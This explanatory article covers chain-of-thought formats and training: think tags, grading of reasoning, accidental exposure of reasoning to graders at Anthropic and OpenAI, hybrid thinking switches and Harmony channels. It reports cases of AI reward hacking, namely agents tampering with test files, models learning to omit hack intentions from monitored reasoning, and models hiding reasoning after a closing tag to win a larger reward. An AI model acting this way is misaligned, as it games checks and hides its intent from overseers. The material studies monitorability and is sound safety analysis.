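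The 8-billion-parameter model scored modestly higher than a version with only the answer reward. Scores rose from 55.0 to 58.2 on the WeMath benchmark, from 61.4 to 63.8 on LogicVista, from 47.3 to 49.4 on MathVision and from 36.7 to 38.3 on DynaMath. The paper credits the thinking reward, but the higher scores come from the full system, which also has the judging reward. A variant that always reasoned scored 48.7 on MathVision, so perhaps a third of the gain there came from letting the model choose when to reason.

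Multiplying the judging, thinking and answer rewards worked better than averaging them. With averaging, the model scored 46.1 on MathVision and 60.7 on LogicVista, slightly worse than with the answer reward alone. An average still gives two-thirds of the reward to an output with the right decision, the right answer and worthless reasoning, while the product gives it nothing beyond the 0.1 for format. The choice of grader made less difference. MathVision scores were 49.7 with GPT-5, 49.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.4 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, so the gain does not seem to depend on one particular grader.

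The developers also tracked the three checks during training. With the answer reward alone, the reasoning and the answer became less consistent with each other in the later stages, which the developers call "reasoning collapse". With the thinking reward, the two stayed almost perfectly consistent. The baseline's collapse is a problem for anyone who wants to learn something from ungraded reasoning.

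The graded model's high consistency is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model was rewarded partly for consistency. A grader can check whether the text supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on that text or wrote it to satisfy the check. Faithfulness depends on whether the model relied on the text, so it needs other tests. Better benchmark scores show that graded reasoning can be more useful to the model, which is reason enough to grade it if nobody plans to use it as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

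### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI plans to use the chain of thought as evidence. In March 2025, it described a monitor, a second model that read an agent's chain of thought, actions and final output. The agent received partly finished code and had to make every test pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments.

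OpenAI found that simply penalising the agent whenever its reasoning mentions a hack does not work. The four outputs that tampered with the test file illustrate why. The penalty makes candid reasoning less likely, but a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by no longer mentioning it. If the hack raises the rest of the reward, the model earns more by continuing to hack without mentioning it.

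OpenAI has since recommended the separation to the whole industry. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 recommending that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment.

The same guidelines recommend that graders penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. The two recommendations are compatible if graders can detect the exploit from the model's actions. In the tampering example, a grader could check whether the test file had changed. It would then give all four outputs 0, candid or not, and only an honest solution would be rewarded. Some exploits leave no such trace, so a grader that can't see the reasoning will sometimes reward a hack that the reasoning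 would have revealed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains why the company accepts that drawback. It treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and notes that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves this out. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and tests monitorability during training and before deployment. A grader that slightly improved the training signal but made models less candid would weaken all of that monitoring.

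The main disagreement is therefore about what the reasoning is for. SAIL-RL uses it to improve answers about pictures, where catching deception matters little. OpenAI wants it to reveal misbehaviour by agents that could do serious damage. For OpenAI's purpose, rewarding a mechanical property such as the language the reasoning is written in seems defensible, since a monitor can't use reasoning it can't read, but rewarding or penalising what the reasoning reveals is much harder to justify.

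### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

A policy against showing graders the reasoning only helps if the training software implements it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their software had shown graders the reasoning despite such a policy.

Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought (CoT) of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader's comment under the post quotes what appears to be Anthropic's own description, which limits the problem to tasks with graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

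A separate, earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error. In Anthropic's defence, it adds that the company's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority.

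The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, applied it to past training runs and found that graders had had access to the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of complete attempts at a task).

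OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. It shared a draft with outside researchers before publication, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence, which has two main parts.

OpenAI first compared graders that were given the reasoning with graders that were not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of the grader without the reasoning whose prompts differed slightly. Access to the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable effect on the rewards.

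OpenAI also measured monitorability, using a score from its earlier research, and found that the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Redwood's objection about rare effects

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but points out that both measurements could miss a rare but important effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal to seek power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those trajectories. The model might learn not to mention such goals. The comparison of graders would be too coarse to detect a change in one score out of a thousand, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed.

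In this scenario, the penalty applies to 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which matches a scenario where the grader marks down 1% of the affected trajectories.) Redwood guesses that a training run might involve ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalty would still apply to 150 million tokens. It suspects that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the total training in most published experiments on how quickly monitorability deteriorates.

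The effect also depends on the algorithm. Redwood assumes that the effect scales with the reasoning's share of the variation in reward. If that share is one part in 10,000 (measured in standard deviations), training on a million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 100 trajectories whose reward depended only on the reasoning. This scaling would not hold under GRPO in groups whose rewards are otherwise tied, because normalisation makes losing a hundredth of a point for a candid remark count as much as losing the entire reward. OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used for these models, so it is unclear whether this applies to them.

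In a partial reply, OpenAI reported several experiments in which it deliberately applied pressure to the chain of thought. It found that the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but would like to see experiments that target habits that appear in one trajectory in a thousand, which might respond quite differently.

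Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accident taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals or other concerning thoughts. Overall, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused Redwood about deploying the models. Even if the models did learn to suppress these signs, their chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action while they were planning it. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of bad goals, which they would have wanted to investigate.

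These judgements require some trust in OpenAI. Redwood notes that the company improved its post in response to questions, but says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting. The size of the training run, which matters most for the argument, is a trade secret.

### Testing whether the reward depends on the reasoning

The definition of reward scope suggests a direct test, which Redwood Research proposes in its post on Anthropic. An auditor changes the reasoning, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes:

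1. Sample finished outputs from every training environment.
2. Replace the reasoning in each one, leaving the question, the actions, the answer and the tags as they were.
3. Score both versions with the reward function used in training.
4. Compare the difference with the variation from scoring the unchanged output several times.

The last step is necessary because a language model grader may give the same text different scores. If the grader is a deterministic script, any difference in score shows that the reward depends on the reasoning.

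The auditor should also add and remove the kinds of statement that a monitor would look for. A grader might ignore most of the reasoning and react only to an admission of cheating, and swapping one bland passage for another would not detect this. The audit should give the following results for the rewards discussed above.

| Reward | What it reads | Change to the reasoning that could alter the score |
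|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy | The final answer | None, if the script searches only the answer span |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, helpfulness | The final summary | None |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, safety | The whole response | Adding or removing harmful content |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, language | The words of the reasoning | Translating part of it |
| Zeng and colleagues, length penalty | The lengths of both spans | Shortening or extending it |
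| *SAIL-RL*, thinking | The reasoning, checked against the question, image and answer | Adding an error, an invented fact or a gap in the argument |

A simpler check is to read the exact text the grader receives, since reasoning that isn't there can't affect the score. Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of samples contain exposed reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones include none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, 100 samples would miss the problem 22% of the time. At the 0.01% rate of Anthropic's smaller error, they would miss it 99% of the time, so detecting errors that rare requires an automated test over tens of thousands of samples.

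Neither check takes much work. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

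### Influences that the reward scope does not control

A training run that passes this audit can still make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. Developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on the outputs of an older one. If the older model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new one may do the same, even if no grader has read the new model's reasoning. In R1's cold start, DeepSeek deliberately shaped the reasoning in a similar way, using polished examples to teach the model a conversational style.

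A model may also do part of its reasoning in the answer span, where every grader can read it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this happens with Anthropic's models, which do not sharply separate the reasoning and answer spans. He guesses that these models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidental exposure is not the main reason.

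Redwood Research notes in its review that researchers have also seen reinforcement learning on outputs alone change the chain of thought. Redwood thinks this effect and inheritance from older models could each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It warns AI companies and outside activists against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

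## How the tags spread to later models and became an on/off switch

Fine-tuning a model on an older model's outputs teaches it their format as well as their content. Many later models got R1's think tags this way. The tags also spread through researchers who copied DeepSeek's prompts and rewards, and through the software that runs models, which often separates the reasoning from the answer before returning them.

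Developers then also used the tags to turn reasoning on or off in a single model. The prompt either leaves the reasoning span open for the model to fill or closes it before the model writes anything.

### Copied rewards, distilled outputs and separate fields

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LMM-R1*, copied the reward. In March 2025 they applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct-3B, a small model that takes images as well as text. They state that their two-part reward follows DeepSeek's:

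$$R = \alpha f + c$$

Here $f$ and $c$ are again the format and accuracy rewards, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the format reward. They reused the format and the reward but trained with PPO instead of GRPO.

Their first training stage used 40,000 maths questions without images. It raised the model's average on five image benchmarks from 36.1% to 39.4%, slightly more than training on image questions did (38.7%). A second stage on varied image questions brought the average to 41.0%. These gains show that the recipe works beyond text-only maths, but not whether the tags helped, because every trained version had the same format reward.

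The tags spread to smaller models through distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on solutions written by R1. Those solutions included the tags, so the smaller models learned to use them too.

Other teams then trained the distilled models further, and the resulting models inherited the tags. For example, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a maths model, was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier methods for training models to decide when to reason, and reports that this distilled model is the only one used with all of them.

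Serving software spreads the separation of reasoning from answer, though not necessarily the tags. DeepSeek supplies a parser with its V4 models and illustrates it with the question "What is 2+2?". The model's raw output is "Simple arithmetic.", followed by a closing think tag and "2 + 2 = 4." The parser returns the first sentence in a field called `reasoning_content` and the second in `content`. An application can read these fields regardless of which delimiters the model used.

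According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model, vLLM has V4's prompt format built in, so developers can send OpenAI-style requests without DeepSeek's own scripts. A new model that uses R1's tags can probably reuse much of an existing parser, which gives model developers a practical reason to keep the tags. But DeepSeek warns that its V4 parser handles only well-formed output and that production systems need more error handling.

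### Evidence of descent from R1

Think tags alone are weak evidence that a model descends from R1. "Think" is an obvious label for reasoning, and Anthropic was already recommending thinking and answer tags to Claude users in May 2024. Qwen3 uses the same tags as R1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) cites R1 as an example of a reasoning model but gives no source for the tags when it describes the chat template. Qwen also had its own reasoning model, QwQ, before R1 came out.

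An explicit acknowledgement, like the one in *LMM-R1*, is much better evidence. So is a documented training step, as with the distilled models, or a long passage of identical wording. For example, Zeng and colleagues kept nearly all of R1-Zero's prompt, including its odd phrase about reasoning "in the mind", which two teams are unlikely to have written independently.

Models with identical tags can have learned their reasoning in very different ways. *LMM-R1* trained its model on questions and reference answers, so the model had to develop its own reasoning under a borrowed reward. R1's distilled models learned to imitate R1's reasoning, including the conversational first-person style that DeepSeek had engineered. A habit that appears in both R1 and a distilled model is therefore not independent evidence about how reasoning models behave.

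### How a prompt turns reasoning on or off

Reasoning takes time and costs money, and many requests don't need it. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 85.7% with reasoning and 40.1% without, but the difference is small or absent on some tests of ordinary chat. A hybrid model lets a developer turn reasoning on or off without running two models.

The software makes the choice at the end of the prompt:

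1. It writes out the conversation, followed by the special token that opens the assistant's turn.
2. To start reasoning, it adds an opening think tag, or lets the model write one.
3. To skip reasoning, it adds a complete but empty think block, or just a closing think tag.
4. The model continues with the kind of text that followed the same ending in its training data.

With the notation used earlier for the delimiters, the first mode produces reasoning and an answer with probability

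$$P(r \mid q, O_r)\; P(a \mid q, O_r, r, C_r)$$

and the second produces only an answer, with probability $P(a \mid q, O_r, C_r)$ if the prompt contains an empty block. The weights are the same in both modes. The prompt simply puts the model in a different position in the template.

This can work even on a model that nobody trained to have two modes. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt called NoThinking that opens the reasoning span, inserts the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closes the span. The model processes this sentence as if it had written it, and usually goes straight to a solution. Training makes the switch more reliable, and Qwen has described that training in some detail.

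### Qwen3's empty block

Qwen trained its flagship Qwen3 models in four stages after pre-training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, which Qwen calls Thinking Mode Fusion.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the switch and using the think tags consistently.

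The third stage created the switch by adding a non-thinking mode. To avoid damaging the reasoning the model had just learned, the Qwen team used the second-stage model to generate the examples with reasoning and kept only suitable ones. The examples without reasoning cover coding, maths, translation, creative writing, role-playing and other tasks.

In a non-thinking example, the user's message ends with the flag `/no_think`, and the assistant's turn begins with an empty pair of think tags, followed by the response. There is a blank line between the tags and another after the closing tag. In a thinking example, the tags contain reasoning, and the flag is `/think` or is left out, since thinking is the default. Some conversations contain several flags at random points, and the model learns to follow the most recent one.

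The empty block is the same pattern that DeepSeek treated as a fault in R1. Qwen kept the block in the non-thinking examples to keep the format of all responses consistent and to let developers force non-thinking mode. If a developer sets `enable_thinking=False`, the template writes the whole empty block into the prompt, as *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) shows in full.

Qwen3 therefore has two off switches. The flag is an instruction, so it works only if the model writes the empty block itself. The template setting adds the block before generation starts, so it is always present.

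NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls this arrangement redundant. Its developers kept the two flags but dropped the empty block, because explicit flags switched modes more reliably than template cues in their early experiments. A flag may be better at conveying that the user wants a direct answer, whereas a prefilled block guarantees only that the model starts after the reasoning span, not what it writes next.

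Qwen also uses the closing tag to cut reasoning short. When the reasoning reaches a length the user has set, the software stops the model and inserts a sentence explaining that time is limited and it must give its solution now, followed by a closing think tag. The model then answers from the reasoning it has completed. According to the Qwen team, this ability emerged from mixing the two modes, without specific training. The inserted sentence is in the first person, so a reader of the transcript could easily mistake it for the model's own decision to stop.

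Qwen trained its six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation instead of the four stages, so the switch spread the same way R1's tags had. The smaller models first learned to imitate larger models' outputs in both modes. They then generated their own responses in either mode and were trained to bring their token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

### DeepSeek-V3.1's single token

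DeepSeek (2025) released V3.1 on 21 August 2025 as "one model, two modes". The company's app has a button for switching between them.

According to DeepSeek's model card, the prompts for the two modes differ by one token. Both begin with a start-of-text token, the system prompt, a user token, the question and an assistant token. The thinking prompt then ends with an opening think tag, and the non-thinking prompt ends with a closing think tag that has no opening tag before it.

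A lone closing tag can work for a language model, though it would be an error in HTML, because the model needs only a consistent association between the tag and what follows. In R1's format, a closing think tag always came just before the answer. It also comes before every earlier reply in a V3.1 conversation, because the template deletes old reasoning but keeps the closing tag.

DeepSeek built V3.1 from the V3 base model. It first trained the model to handle longer text, using 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000, and then post-trained it into a hybrid. DeepSeek does not explain in the model card how post-training taught the model to associate each ending with a mode, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek mixed the two kinds of example as Qwen did.

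### Reasoning after the closing tag

A closed block controls where the model's text goes, but the model can still reason in its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. They used a GPT-5.5 judge to check whether the text before each final answer contained at least one explicit step of inference. On a sample of 402 such texts, the judge agreed with five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

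When the models' thinking was switched off, the judge found explicit inference in about 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% to open-ended maths problems. For V4-Flash, the figure on the maths problems was 99.9%. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning lowered the overall figure on these problems to 62%, but also reduced accuracy.

How often Qwen3-32B's responses contain inference seems to depend on the type of question, even when the underlying problem is the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms. The judge found inference in 87% of responses to the original questions, 90% when the model had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was right.

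These rates overstate the problem, because a single equation counts as inference and a good answer to a maths problem normally shows some working. Qwen's non-thinking training data included maths, so its models were probably doing what they had learned to do. Still, "non-thinking" is a misleading name for a mode that often produces a full derivation. *Negative Self-Distillation* describes a method for improving reasoning while keeping Qwen3 in non-thinking mode throughout, so any reasoning the model learns has to appear in the answer span.

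### When training rewards a closed block

Reasoning after the closing tag becomes a bigger problem if the reward treats a closed block as proof that the model hasn't reasoned. Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train models to choose when to reason. To discourage needless reasoning, they reward a correct answer more in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode.

AutoThink, one of these methods, gives the following basic rewards:

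| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The prompt already contains an opening think tag, so the program can identify the mode from the start of the response. A response that begins with a closing think tag counts as non-thinking, whatever comes afterwards.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ when it reasons and $s$ when it answers without any reasoning. Its expected reward is $p$ if it reasons inside the span and $2s - (1-s) = 3s - 1$ if it answers without reasoning. If it closes the span and then reasons just as well in the answer, its expected reward is $3p - 1$.

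With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, these rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.4. The developers intended the model to reason inside the span in this case, but moving the reasoning earns nearly twice the reward. Moving it also earns more than ordinary reasoning whenever $p$ is above one half, and more than answering directly whenever reasoning helps at all.

Gan and colleagues found this behaviour in AutoThink. In their example, the model closes the span immediately, then works through a problem about a 9-kilometre walk, still writing "Wait" and "Alternatively" as it reasons. It writes a second closing think tag before giving the correct answer, 204, and qualifies for the larger reward. After AutoThink's first stage of training, supposedly non-thinking responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for thinking responses.

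Two earlier methods had tried to prevent it. Thinkless added supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples to fix the form of each mode, which worked well but took a lot of compute. AdaptThink set one maximum length for all non-thinking responses. However, a complete chain of thought for an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. A limit high enough to allow plain solutions to hard problems therefore also lets the model reason about easy ones, while a lower limit penalises those plain solutions.

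### Setting a separate limit for each question

Gan and colleagues set the limit from the model's own responses to the same question. Some of those responses reason inside the span and then present a solution after the closing tag. A real non-thinking response should be about as long as that solution, since neither is supposed to include any exploration or checking. Their limit is

$$L = 2 \times \text{average length of the solutions that follow the reasoning}$$

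or 1,000 tokens if none of the sampled responses used the thinking mode. If two responses contain solutions of 400 and 600 tokens, for example, the limit is 1,000. A non-thinking response within the limit earns AutoThink's usual reward, and a longer one gets −2, even if it is correct.

The table shows the effect on four responses to one question, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Response | AutoThink's basic reward | With the length limit |
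|---|---|---|
| Reasons inside the span, correct | 1 (+0.45) | 1 (+1.34) |
| Reasons inside the span, wrong | 0 (−0.45) | 0 (+0.45) |
| Answers directly, wrong | −1 (−1.34) | −1 (−0.45) |
| Closes the span and then reasons past the limit, correct | 2 (+1.34) | −2 (−1.34) |

The limit reverses the incentive. It also gives the wrong response in thinking mode a positive advantage, because the penalty lowers the group's average. This should happen less often as the model stops exceeding the limit.

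To check for hidden reasoning, Gan and colleagues measured the share of non-thinking responses that contained expressions such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". With AutoThink's basic reward, this share rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 94.2% at step 500. With the limit, it was 5.1% at step 500, and in the final model it was below 10% on each of their five maths benchmarks.

Training also raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 37.0% to 41.0% and cut its average response length from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, a reduction of about 54%. (The paper gives the reduction as 46.2%, but that is the share that remained.) A 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens after training, and its accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.2%.

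The smaller model saved tokens mostly by reasoning more briefly rather than by switching reasoning off. On AIME 2024, it skipped reasoning in only 1.7% of its responses, yet average length fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537. A likely cause is that training allowed only 16,000 tokens, half the testing limit, so a response that reasoned for too long would have run out of space before its answer. The larger model skipped reasoning more often, in 14.3% of responses on AIME 2024 and 58.3% on the Minerva benchmark.

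The test for hidden reasoning is also rather weak. A model can explore and check its work without writing "Wait", and a length limit encourages it to drop such words to save space. Reasoning that fits within twice the length of a normal solution still earns the full reward. The method therefore limits token use by preventing long reasoning after the closing tag, but it doesn't show that the remaining non-thinking responses contain no reasoning.

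Gan and colleagues trained only on maths, where a program can check the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model used about half as many tokens as before, but its score fell from 36.9% to 35.9%. In setting their limit, they also assumed that solutions in the thinking mode contain no further reasoning. That is reasonable for models distilled from R1, whose solutions usually contain none, but it would fail for a model that often keeps reasoning after the closing tag.

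### Templates in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, according to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). V4-Pro has the same two prompt endings as V3.1. The table compares these endings with Qwen's templates.

| Model | Date | Delimiter | Who writes the opening one | How to switch reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | May 2025 (report) | Think tags | The model | `/no_think` in a message, or an empty block in the prompt |
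| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 2025 | Think tags | The prompt | Not possible, as it has only a thinking mode |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Think tags | The prompt | A closing think tag in the prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | Think tags | The prompt | A closing think tag in the prompt |

Tags and reasoning settings vary across other model families. Kimi's delimiter has triangles instead of angle brackets, while Mistral's Magistral writes ordinary think tags. The supplement to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists further differences. The template for GLM-4.6V-Flash adds `/nothink` to the user's messages when thinking is off. Two Qwen3.8 models put their reasoning setting in the system turn, and Seed-OSS puts its thinking budget in a separate turn.

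Many developers now offer levels of reasoning as well as a switch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results for three modes, called Non-Think, High and Max. The think tags can turn reasoning on or off but can't set how much the model should do. For Max, DeepSeek's software therefore starts the prompt with a written instruction, placed before the system message. The instruction is to use the "absolute maximum" of reasoning effort, test the logic against edge cases and write down every rejected hypothesis.

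DeepSeek had deliberately kept this sort of advice out of R1-Zero's template. V4 may check its work in Max mode simply because the prompt tells it to, so a researcher studying that behavior needs to know about the instruction.

The default mode can also depend on how someone accesses the model. DeepSeek's own interface runs V4-Pro with thinking on at the High level by default, while in vLLM's examples a request with no reasoning settings gets the non-thinking mode. The same question could therefore return a long chain of thought through DeepSeek's interface and an empty reasoning field through vLLM.

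Reasoning no longer always follows an opening think tag. DeepSeek's software can put a special "action" token straight after the tag, and V4 then writes a short routing decision, such as "Search" or "Answer", to determine whether a question requires a web search. V4.1-Flash, V4's successor in the Flash line, came out on 9 September 2026. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, an update on 17 October changed the weights but not the prompt format.

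## Channels, tool calls and reasoning kept between turns

A model that can search the web or run code often needs to reason again after it receives the result. Its output may then contain many stretches of reasoning separated by tool calls and results, which doesn't fit the format of a single think block followed by an answer. OpenAI's Harmony format, introduced in August 2025 with the open-weight gpt-oss models, handles this by labelling every message the model writes. Developers also need a rule for how much of the earlier reasoning to include in the model's later input.

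### Why one reasoning span is not enough

Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model can work out that it needs a weather function, but it can't answer until the software has run that function and put the result in the context. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its models, describes such a sequence as a series of steps $(r_t, a_t, o_t)$. In step $t$, $r_t$ is a stretch of reasoning, $a_t$ is an action, such as a tool call, and $o_t$ is the result the tool returns. MiniMax calls this interleaved thinking. For the first two steps, the model supplies the probabilities

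$$P(r_1, a_1 \mid q)\; P(r_2, a_2 \mid q, r_1, a_1, o_1)$$

There is no factor for $o_1$ because the model doesn't write it. With a single think block, the model would have to finish reasoning before its first tool call and could not revise its plan after an unexpected result.

A tool call is neither reasoning nor a reply. In R1's layout, everything after the closing think tag is the answer, so a parser that recognizes only reasoning and answers would display the call to the user.

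Starting a new think block after each tool result solves part of the problem, but R1's rule deleted old reasoning when the next message arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this made the model reason through the entire problem again for each tool call. If each of ten steps needs 500 tokens of new reasoning, a model that also repeats all its earlier reasoning at every step writes 27,500 tokens instead of 5,000.

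DeepSeek also had to teach the model to combine reasoning with tool use, because its existing examples showed only one or the other. It wrote a system prompt that told the model to make tool calls within its reasoning. The model managed this only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

### Messages and channels in Harmony

OpenAI divides a Harmony conversation into messages, each with a header and some content. The header names the writer's role, which is system, developer, user or assistant, or the name of a tool. An assistant message also has a channel. Seven special tokens mark the structure:

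| Special token | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Start | The beginning of a message and its header |
| Channel | The channel name comes next |
| Constrain | The data type of a tool call comes next |
| Message | The header is over and the content begins |
| End | The message is complete |
| Call | The model wants to run a tool, so the software should stop generating |
| Return | The model has finished its reply, so the software should stop generating |

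The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, and the final channel holds the reply to the user. Calls to functions defined by the developer normally go on the commentary channel, while calls to the two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, normally go on the analysis channel.

The commentary channel can also contain a preamble, a short message in which the model tells the user what it is about to do. To decide what to display, an application therefore has to check whether a commentary message is addressed to a tool or is a preamble for the user.

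The channel names are ordinary words after a special token, so no channel needs its own pair of delimiters. *What Is Reasoning* points out that gpt-oss's prompt doesn't prefill a channel, so the model's output determines whether a response begins with analysis. The developer can influence how much the model reasons by adding a line such as "Reasoning: high" to the system message.

### A weather question from start to finish

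OpenAI's guide to the format includes a request for the weather in San Francisco. The conversation develops as follows:

1. The software writes a system message with the model's identity, the date, the reasoning level and the permitted channels. It adds a developer message that asks for a friendly tone and defines the function `get_current_weather`.
2. It adds the user's question, "What is the weather like in SF?", followed by a start token and the word "assistant".
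3. The model opens the analysis channel, writes "Need to use function get_current_weather." and ends the message.
4. The model starts a second message on the commentary channel and addresses it to the function. After the constrain token it names the data format, JSON, then writes `{"location":"San Francisco"}` and the call token. The software stops generating.
5. The software runs the function and appends a message that has the function's name as its role and `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}` as its content.
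6. It opens a new assistant message and gives the model the whole sequence, including the sentence from step 3.
7. The model can now reason further, call another tool or open the final channel. It might reply that San Francisco is sunny and 20 degrees, and finish with the return token.

When the software stores the reply, it replaces the return token with an end token, since the return token is only a signal to stop. If the user then asks about Tokyo, the next prompt contains the first question, the call, the result and the reply, but not the sentence from step 3.

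### Why OpenAI advises against showing the analysis channel

OpenAI warns that it did not train gpt-oss's chain of thought to the same safety standard as its final answers. The model could refuse a dangerous request in the final channel after writing some of the harmful details in the analysis channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning may reveal information the developer wanted to keep private, such as the instructions in the developer message.

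The guide therefore tells developers not to show raw reasoning to end users. It recommends showing a summary instead, as in ChatGPT, where a second model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. OpenAI still wants developers and safety researchers to have access to the raw text.

The lower standard is consistent with OpenAI's wish to avoid grading the reasoning. Hiding the analysis channel keeps an application's users from seeing harmful text by accident, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone can download gpt-oss and read every channel.

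### When to drop the reasoning and when to pass it back

OpenAI's retention rule depends on whether the model has finished its reply. If the last assistant message was a tool call, the software should pass back all the analysis messages since the previous final message. Once the model writes a new final message, the software should drop them. Function calls on the commentary channel can stay.

The rule keeps a plan available while the model carries it out and frees the space afterwards. Taken literally, it also deletes calls to built-in tools, which normally go on the analysis channel, so a Python calculation would disappear from the history while the weather lookup remained. If the user asks the model how it reached its answer, the model can no longer see its reasoning and has to reconstruct an explanation from the question, the reply and any remaining tool calls.

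DeepSeek-V3.2 has a similar rule, but a new user message triggers the deletion. Until then, the reasoning stays through any number of tool results. The two rules usually have the same effect because users tend to wait for a reply. But if a user interrupts a series of tool calls, gpt-oss's rule keeps the unfinished reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.2's deletes it.

Some coding tools, such as Roo Code and Terminus, accidentally trigger DeepSeek's rule because they present tool results to the model as user messages, so the template deletes the reasoning after every call. DeepSeek recommends using its models without thinking in such tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, V3.2 scored 39.3 in Terminus without thinking and 46.4 in Claude Code, another coding tool, with thinking. The comparison changes both the tool and the mode, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

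### What goes wrong in practice

The most common mistake is probably losing the reasoning as it passes between two programs. A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) complained that many developers weren't passing the reasoning back. It blamed OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many other companies have copied and which had no standard field for returning reasoning. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* recommends naming the field `reasoning`, but DeepSeek uses `reasoning_content` and MiniMax's own interface uses `reasoning_details`. A program that doesn't recognise the field may discard it.

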